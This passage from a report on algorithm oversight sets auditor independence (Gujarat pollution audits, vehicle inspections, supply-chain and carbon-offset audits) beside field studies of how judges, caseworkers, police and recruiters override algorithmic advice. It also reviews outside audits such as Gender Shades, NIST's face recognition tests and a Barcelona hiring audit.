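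The improvement came mostly from reductions in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The average improvement also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

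### The same auditors under both systems

Some firms worked in both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When the researchers compared each of these firms with itself, they found it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. The difference in reporting therefore cannot be explained only by more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

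A stricter version of this comparison subtracts the college's reading from the auditor's, to account for any change in the plants themselves. It gives a similar estimate, but it uses far fewer readings and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The experiment had too few plants to test the four parts separately, so it can't show which of them produced the results. The parts probably depend on one another. Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if the only change were a flat fee, and they could bribe the auditor they were given if the only change were random assignment. Without rechecks, auditors might have taken the higher pay without doing better audits.

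The bonus for accuracy may have led auditors to report more pollution. The pollution they reported under the new system had been falling, and then it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the bonus started for all these auditors at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

People often cite Gujarat as evidence about how auditors are paid. Raji and colleagues, for example, describe the result as more accurate audits when a common pool pays the auditor, which credits one part of the package with the effect of all four. A government that set up a central fund without the rechecks would be trying something that wasn't tested in Gujarat.

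Duflo and colleagues, making strong assumptions, tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The central fund used money raised for the study, so nobody had to persuade the plants to pay for audits they couldn't control. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

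### Inspectors who want their customers back

A fixed fee doesn't make an inspector independent if the customer can go elsewhere next time. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Where the government fixes the price of a test, a garage can't compete on price, but it may still gain by passing a driver, who may then come back for years of repairs.

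*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in the state. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition increased leniency most at new stations, which had few regular customers. The effect was also stronger for older cars, whose results are easier to manipulate. A mechanic can temporarily adjust an older car or test a different car in its place, whereas newer cars store their own fault codes.

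The study was observational, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. However, Bennett and colleagues show that differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the result. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found the same pattern in 22.5 million Swedish inspections, even though Sweden had designed its market to discourage leniency.

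Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

In global supply chains, the effect of payment looks much smaller. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the company buying its goods did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the result. But a factory can change between audits, and nobody rechecked the auditors' findings.

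The effect may be small because the buyer nearly always decided who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but can't easily choose a different auditor has less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat had. If so, choosing the auditor matters more than paying, but this study wasn't designed to separate the two.

### Auditors who sell other services

An auditor who also hopes to sell consulting has more to lose by upsetting a client. The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting.

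Raji and colleagues collect broader evidence. In one study, financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. In another, pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold them other services. But a further study found that such sales, although they could lower the quality of legally required audits, had no effect on independent reports for the targets of company takeovers.

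A firm that audits a hiring program may hope to be paid to repair it. The Digital Services Act addresses this conflict of interest fairly directly by banning auditors from selling related services around the time of an audit.

### Familiarity, expertise and rotation

In the supply chain study, audit teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. The study controlled for how many times the factory had been audited, so improvement from one audit to the next doesn't fully explain the difference.

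However, the same study found that teams with more auditing experience recorded more violations, with diminishing returns, and that a team whose best-trained member had taken seven extra courses recorded about one more violation. The best auditor therefore seems to be one who is very experienced at auditing but new to the factory.

That combination is harder to get when each client is complicated. A financial auditor has to learn how a company keeps its books, and an auditor of a large platform might need months just to understand its data on housing advertisements. Replacing the auditor means losing that knowledge. Raji and colleagues find the same trade-off in food safety, where inspectors who make frequent visits to a plant learn more about it but are also easier to pressure or bribe.

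Studies of compulsory auditor rotation have mixed results. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate, but lets the company keep the same audit firm. One study found few benefits from this rule, but also found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that a new partner notices old mistakes.

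Changing the audit firm may uncover more violations than changing only the lead auditor. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel analysed 11,099 factory audits for one global clothing brand in a chapter of Palmarozzo's *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023). Auditors from a different firm than last time recorded about 29 percent more new violations than a new lead auditor from the same firm. When the same lead auditor returned, the number was about 30 percent lower.

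Even so, Gujarat's old system already limited each firm to three years at a plant, and its auditors still made up readings. A firm that has to leave one plant can use its reputation for leniency to win work at another.

### When the buyer's own staff find more

In Palmarozzo's study, the brand used both its own employees and hired auditing firms to inspect its suppliers. The employees recorded 57 percent more new violations than the firms, which goes against the usual preference for outside auditors.

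The brand tended to send its own auditors to worse factories, which would have made those auditors look better at finding problems. Palmarozzo therefore compared audits of the same type, from the same country and year, at factories with similar previous results. A strict auditor can also inflate the count by reporting trivial problems, but the result was similar for major violations alone.

The explanation is probably that an audit can fail in two ways. An auditor may cover up for the factory, or may do a quick job because nobody is watching. Hiring an outside firm is meant to prevent the first but can make the second more likely. The brand's employees had no reason to protect the factory, and their employer wanted to learn about problems such as blocked fire exits before journalists did. Hired auditors also recorded about 21 percent more new violations at the same factories once the brand's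 own staff did some of the audits in that country, perhaps because the brand could now compare their work with its own staff's.

In algorithm auditing, these employees would be called second-party auditors, as would the invented city's audit team when it tests the vendor's software. The result suggests that the team could outperform a hired consultant, provided the city wants to know what is wrong with the software. If the mayor has just told the press that the fraud score is fair, the city has much the same interest as the vendor, and the comparison with the clothing brand no longer applies.

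### Checking the auditors

Another option is to let companies keep hiring their auditors but have someone inspect the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in American finance. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect produced better audits than auditors it couldn't. The auditors it couldn't inspect mostly audited foreign companies and worked under different national laws, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

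The Gujarat experiment provides tentative support. Near its end, audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked in the old system began to report more accurately there, even though the plants still chose and paid them, presumably because they realised their readings might be checked. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that rechecks alone would achieve much, because lenient auditors would still find it easier to get hired.

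### From smokestacks to algorithms

Most rules for algorithm audits, including the Digital Services Act and New York City's law on hiring software, let companies choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did. Requirements about qualifications, time limits and penalties are worth having, but Gujarat's experience suggests they are not enough, since its old system had all three.

A regulator could copy the new system by charging each company a fee, randomly assigning it an auditor from an approved list, having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests, and paying auditors more for results that held up. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. The list would also have to be long enough for random assignment to make a difference.

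Software is in one respect easier to recheck than a plant's emissions, which can change in the days between two visits. A saved copy of a scoring program should give the same scores when it is run again on the same claims. If an auditor misreported how often the invented city's fraud score flagged recent movers, a second team could prove it the same day.

The analogy is much weaker when it comes to deciding what the numbers mean. In Gujarat, everyone knew what to measure, where to measure it and what the limit was. Fairness often has neither an agreed measure nor a limit. In the invented city, suppose investigators find fraud in 30 percent of the flagged claims from recent movers and from other claimants alike:

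| | Recent movers | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 240 of 800 (30%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) |
| Honest claimants flagged, as a share of the whole group | 560 of 5,000 (11%) | 840 of 45,000 (2%) |

One auditor concludes from the first row that the program is fair, since a flag is equally reliable for both groups. Another concludes from the second row that it is unfair, since movers are six times as likely to face a needless investigation. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so a recheck would confirm both reports. An accuracy bonus would not help either, because it could only reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checked them.

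This makes the choice of auditor more important, because a software vendor may only need an auditor who sincerely prefers the first row, whereas a plant in Gujarat needed one willing to lie. A similar problem arises with safety, because there is no agreed limit on how often a general-purpose AI model may give dangerous advice, and a test may miss rare but serious failures.

Carbon offsets are probably a closer comparison than smokestacks. A company buys an offset to pay for a project that cuts emissions elsewhere. The project's developer chooses and pays an auditor, who has to judge what would have happened without the money, which nobody can measure directly. More than 80 percent of issued credits might not represent real reductions, according to *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025).

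Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes another study by the same two researchers, of 95 projects that had greatly overstated their benefits. Among the largest offset registry's approved auditors that were still active, 64 percent had been involved in such projects. That is too many to blame on a few bad firms, and Giles blamed the system in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). But the researchers started with projects already known to be bad and had no comparison group of auditors paid by someone else. Such auditors might have done better, but they would still have had to guess what would have happened without the project.

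A regulator of algorithms should therefore decide what an audit measures before deciding who conducts it. Raji and colleagues recommend replacing broad questions like "Is there bias?" with narrower ones, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of US housing law. For the fraud score, the regulator could specify which row of the table counts and how large a gap is acceptable. This is a political choice, and a narrow test can miss other harms, but without one an independent auditor has nothing definite to check.

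Gujarat also had a regulator that plants feared. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could now shut them down on the basis of an honest report. If a vendor faces no consequences when its program fails an audit, it may ignore even an honest report.

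## How officials and recruiters use algorithmic advice at work

Frontline staff see far more of an algorithm's output than any auditor does, and many offices record the software's recommendation and the employee's decision. Researchers have used these records to study judges, child welfare workers, police officers and recruiters. Unlike most experiments, these studies cover trained staff whose mistakes can hurt people.

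### What an override rate can hide

Suppose caseworkers in the invented city override 5 percent of the fraud program's recommendations. The program might be right 95 percent of the time, and careful caseworkers might catch every mistake. Or the program might be wrong 20 percent of the time, and exhausted caseworkers might override 5 percent of its recommendations almost at random. An inspector who sees only the override rate can't tell which is happening.

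Agreement with algorithmic advice also doesn't prove that staff relied on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. If a judge had already decided to jail someone and then cited the score, the record would make it appear that the judge had followed it.

Checking how the cases turned out would help, but the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed, as in the Dane County bail trial. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A judge who overrides the algorithm by jailing more people may have a low rearrest rate simply because only the safest defendants are released.

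### Call screeners with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment. Call screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk to the children. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop the riskiest calls, which the program marked as "mandatory". For a time, the program wrongly read some facts about families as zero, so some of its scores were wrong.

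De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 calls and compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the program should have produced. Screeners investigated 66 percent of the calls marked mandatory and overrode the rest, even though overriding a mark took an extra step. They investigated 57 percent of the calls marked mandatory by mistake.

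Screeners coped better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who visited the investigated families offered services to more than half of those in the first group but only 15 percent in the second, which suggests that the screeners were right to investigate more of the first group.

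The screeners could do this without knowing that a score was wrong, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a database where the facts were still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the screeners had learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill.

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the program should have calculated, so it shows that screeners could cope with a malfunction. That is easier than catching the mistakes of a program that works as designed. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. Although screeners corrected many individual cases, they don't seem to have discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have noticed it if the program had displayed the facts behind each score.

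De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An overseer may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, and a single override rate would not show the difference.

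### Which judges beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

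To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would also release 80, choosing those with the lowest scores. The judge releases 72 of these, and 12 of the 72 miss court or commit a new offence. The judge jails the other eight, so nobody knows what they would have done. If none of the eight would have missed court or committed a new offence, the algorithm's total is 12 and the judge did worse, but if all eight would have, its total is 20 and the judge did better.

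Other judges' cases can help fill the gap because the court assigned cases almost at random. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases nearly everyone with a low score, and 14 of every 80 get into trouble. The first judge's low-scoring defendants should be similar to the colleague's, so the algorithm's total would be about 14, two fewer than the first judge's 16. Real judges are rarely that lenient, so the researchers estimated the figure from the trend across all judges.

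Without this step, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have ranged from none to 98 percent, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants. With it, Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent did worse. On average, judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

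The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor couldn't have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

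The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such pattern.

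The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a city couldn't rely on them to choose which judges may override the algorithm. The results also depend on the city's law, which lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence. Sentencing judges have other aims too, so a later arrest wouldn't prove that an override was a mistake.

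### Recommendations and race in Kentucky

Kentucky judges saw risk predictions without recommendations for years. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed what judges did, even though the predictions stayed the same. The wording of advice can therefore matter as well as its accuracy.

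The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's reform produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

It also widened the racial gap in jailing. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and among defendants with low or moderate risk, judges overrode them more often for black defendants than for white defendants. Identical recommendations for two defendants can therefore still increase inequality if judges follow one and override the other. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners investigated slightly fewer reports about black children and slightly more about white children after the county introduced the score.

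### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers yes-or-no questions, and the software rates the woman's risk of further violence at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. Women with high scores may get police patrols or a place in a shelter, while those with low scores mostly get follow-up calls. Police had made more than three million of these assessments by 2018, according to the Interior Ministry's account of the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018).

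Police officers accept the algorithm's score about 95 percent of the time, officials told the New York Times for an investigation republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study.

The figure is also hard to interpret because officers may raise a score but not lower it, as a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explains. The rule makes sense, since wrongly lowering a score could lead to a death. But an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, which is recorded as acceptance, so the override rate only includes disagreement from officers who think a score is too low.

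Officers can also influence a score before they see it, through the answers they record. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that in England and Wales, victims' recorded answers to a similar questionnaire depended partly on which officer filled it in. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling behaviour and weakest for those about physical injuries. If the same happens in Spain, an officer who accepts every score may still greatly influence the results.

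The evidence on outcomes is worrying but incomplete. About 8 percent of women with a negligible score and 14 percent of those with a low score later reported further harm. The Times found risk scores for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of these scores were negligible or low. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

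The score does seem to contain useful information. About 83 percent of active cases had low ratings in 2024, but only 56 percent of the 98 victims did. By this crude comparison, which mixes different years, a killing was nearly four times as likely in a case with a higher rating. The difference in danger may have been larger, because police gave those women more protection. That protection creates another version of the missing outcome problem, because a high score looks like a false alarm if patrols keep a violent man away.

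These figures don't show whether officers' overrides helped, which would require comparing women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left alone. Individual cases show that a second overseer may not judge the risk independently. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court for a restraining order the day after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge had the power to correct the police assessment but refused the order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

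In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of its domestic violence system (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). Sanz Gallardo writes in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) that the new version drops the lowest risk category and requires officers to record more about the context of each case. Recording more may improve the information behind a score, but it takes time that many officers lack.

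### Recruiters in Denmark

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and found that recruiters ignored the list for 37 percent of them.

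The study measured whether women and men in the database had the same chance of selection. A ratio of 1 means that they did, and a ratio of 0.8 means that women had 80 percent of men's chance:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone, if recruiters had contacted its top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and could then search for more | 0.85 |

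Recruiters who used the list corrected some of its imbalance when they chose candidates from it, and their own later searches were even more balanced, with a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together were fairer than either alone. They also found that balance improved as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Among recruiters who ignored the list, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates who appeared on their screens and 0.81 for those they contacted.

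But the recruiters decided when to use the list, so they may have used it for different kinds of jobs. The study compared women and men across the whole database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. A vacancy for an electrician will therefore tend to produce a lower ratio than one for a receptionist, even if the recruiter is fair. The algorithm's own picks were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), which suggests that the type of job explains at least a little of the difference.

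Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers hired, only that about 15 percent of the people its recruiters contacted responded positively. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive responses, so quality did not obviously fall, but a candidate's interest in a job doesn't show how well they would do it. Angelova and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which the hiring managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

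### When staff catch errors

The four main settings differ in ways that might explain the results:

| | Information beyond the advice | Time | Freedom to disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County screeners | The call and the family's full records | Enough to check records | Supervisor had to approve dropping the riskiest calls | Resisted many faulty scores |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | A short report with details the algorithm didn't use | Hearings of under five minutes | Complete | About 90 percent did worse than the algorithm |
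| Spanish police | Interviews, witnesses and other records | Often very little | Could only raise the score | Accepted about 95 percent of scores, with unknown effects |
| Danish recruiters | A searchable database of CVs | Less in busy periods | Complete | Contacted a more balanced group than the algorithm would have |

Authority to override an algorithm is not enough to improve decisions. The bail judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and most of them made worse decisions by doing so. Allegheny County's screeners had less freedom but better information, because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to a child. The judges usually decided from the report before the hearing began.

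Officers also need time to gather information. In Seville province, about 20 new cases of gender violence reach the military police every day, and in some parts of Spain one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Officers can interview neighbours and check other records, but often don't. VioGén had rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low before her husband killed her in 2022, and her neighbours told the Times that police never interviewed them. An officer who knows only the answers to the questionnaire has little basis for disagreeing with a score calculated from them.

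The fear of blame can push staff towards the algorithm's advice without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and the number of defendants who got into trouble changed little. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may fear an opponent's campaign advertisement about the case. An opponent can't use a mistaken detention in the same way, because no one can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released.

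All these comparisons are between different jobs in different places, so they can't show how much each condition contributed. Allegheny County's screeners might have done well mainly because the faulty scores conflicted with records they already knew how to read.

### Where field and laboratory results differ

Field studies and experiments have both found that overseers can add bias to an algorithm's advice. Judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants, and participants in Green and Chen's experiments agreed more readily with high risk scores when the defendant was black.

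The studies differ more on whether people trust algorithms too much. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists, whereas Allegheny County's screeners resisted many wrong scores and most of the mid-Atlantic judges trusted the algorithm too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, and reluctance to follow algorithms in predictions about the future, where every forecaster makes visible mistakes. VioGén doesn't fit this pattern well, since officers accept nearly all of its predictions, but they also have little time and can't lower a score.

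In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge did better than the score alone, while in the mid-Atlantic city about one judge in ten beat the algorithm. These results may not conflict, because the Dane County trial used a different score and a different measure of error. It also involved a single judge, who could have been one of the minority who do better than an algorithm.

The conflicting findings on recruitment are the hardest to explain. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment adopted the bias of an AI that favoured men, but Jobindex's recruiters contacted a more balanced group after seeing a list that favoured men. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, while participants in the experiment knew each applicant's gender. The recruiters could also look for other candidates, whereas the participants had to choose one of two. Jobindex could test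 whether the list itself affects whom recruiters contact by showing it for a random half of its vacancies.

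## What outside audits of working systems found and changed

Call screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores without discovering the software fault that caused them. An outsider who compares thousands of results may find such a fault but usually can't repair it. The effect of an outside audit therefore depends on who reads it and whether they can put pressure on the organisation that runs the system.

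### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside audit of AI products is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The companies sold these programs to software developers, so the researchers could use them as any customer would, without needing anyone's permission. They couldn't see the code or the training data.

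In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested commercial gender-classification programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The programs were right 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but their error rates were 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men.

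Worse photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained the mistakes, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and about as sharp as the European ones. Every mistake Microsoft's program made there involved a darker-skinned woman. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The programs may have learned from too few faces or hairstyles like those of the women they misclassified.

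Gebru, one of the two auditors, worked for Microsoft's research division at the time, so she was not a complete outsider. Microsoft's program had the lowest overall error rate, which might look suspicious, but the paper described the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about two months before publication, without saying which company had which result. Computer security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a flaw, to give the maker time to repair it. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos:

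| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM took 66 days. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they probably didn't just train their programs to pass this test.

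Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show that the named companies improved faster, but a later test suggests that they did. By 2020, Amazon had also been through a public audit and updated its program. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that the gap between the best and worst groups was then half a percentage point or less for both Amazon and Microsoft, but 19 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered.

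The same study found large gaps on other face analysis tasks, even at companies that had fixed their known failure on one task. Public audits may therefore get companies to fix what outsiders measure and little else. This is a good reason to choose the test carefully and perhaps to keep part of it secret.

IBM's own retest also shows why it helps to have an outsider repeat the measurement. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who used every answer would get an error rate closer to 17 percent.

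The repairs also created a privacy problem, which the audit had not covered because it measured only accuracy. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial equity, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would pause sales of the technology to police. Campaigners had used *Gender Shades* for two years by then, including in a letter from Amazon shareholders, but the protests are the more obvious cause of these decisions.

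### What the official tests had measured

The audit also influenced the US government's own tests, but Raji and colleagues go too far in crediting it with getting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to measure demographic differences at all. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) states that researchers had known about the effects of age and sex since 2003, and that NIST's regular reports had shown large differences by sex, age and race since 2017.

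The work grew in scale and drew more attention in 2019, when NIST devoted a whole report to demographic differences and cited *Gender Shades* among its reasons. NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. Many of the algorithms mistook one person for another far more often in some groups than in others, but a few highly accurate ones had no detectable difference of this kind when they searched a database of faces.

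NIST also pointed out a common misunderstanding. Many people had cited *Gender Shades* as proof that face recognition was biased, but it tested programs that guess a person's sex. Face recognition compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person, so the audit couldn't prove that it was biased. The two researchers had raised a good question with 1,270 photographs, but answering it for face recognition took an official tester with developers' algorithms and government photographs.

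### Five years of decisions in Barcelona

An organisation that cooperates with an audit can supply records that no customer could reconstruct. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined five years of decisions at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds job candidates for employers.

The audit divides the agency's work into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist from this list, and the employer interviews the candidates and decides. The software handles only the middle of the process, so a person can introduce bias before or after it.

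The data cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. At each stage, the audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The rule has no legal force in Spain, but the audit uses it as a benchmark.

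Overall, the agency seemed to treat women and men alike. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, which means that a woman's chance was about 93 percent of a man's. The picture changes when the shortlists are broken down by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
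| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. The minimum salary of the jobs they were matched with was also €1,147 lower on average. Differences in occupation don't fully explain this gap, because women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27 percent of the matched candidates but under 15 percent of those shortlisted.

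People aged 55 and over make up nearly 16 percent of the city's workforce, but the data contained none. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset before the audit. Only 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates were shortlisted, and none were forwarded to an employer. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as indicative because there were just 285 such entries.

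The figures can't establish discrimination, because the data don't include candidates' qualifications or experience. A quarter of the entries also lack the candidate's gender. In every pay band, men's shortlisting rate was below their overall rate of 11.9 percent, which is possible only if the pay analysis leaves out many entries. One person can appear in hundreds of entries, so the usual significance tests make the results look more certain than they are.

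The auditor also couldn't determine whether the differences came from the candidates, the software or the analysts. TalentClue gave neither the agency nor the auditor access to its method for matching and ranking people. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did so. The lack of records may be the audit's most useful finding, because the agency can start recording searches, and ask why an analyst would need a filter for sex, without knowing what caused the pay gap.

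The results also changed over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of the fall came from the overall shortlisting rate halving, from about 18 to 9 percent, but the gap also shrank relative to that rate, from roughly 36 percent of it to 14 percent. An auditor who looked only at 2022 might therefore have reported a small problem and missed the serious one that an audit in 2017 would have found.

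Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas, an audit company that might be paid to do such monitoring. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdón Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with New York's hiring law. The recommendation still follows from the figures. An EU research project supported the audit, and the funding conditions limited it to bias and fairness, so it didn't assess privacy or whether the platform found good candidates.

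The published audit recommends documenting search terms and requiring vendors to provide evaluation results as a condition of purchase. It doesn't report that Barcelona Activa changed anything. The newest data were almost four years old when the audit came out, which makes the findings easier for an agency to dismiss.

### When a vendor commissions the audit

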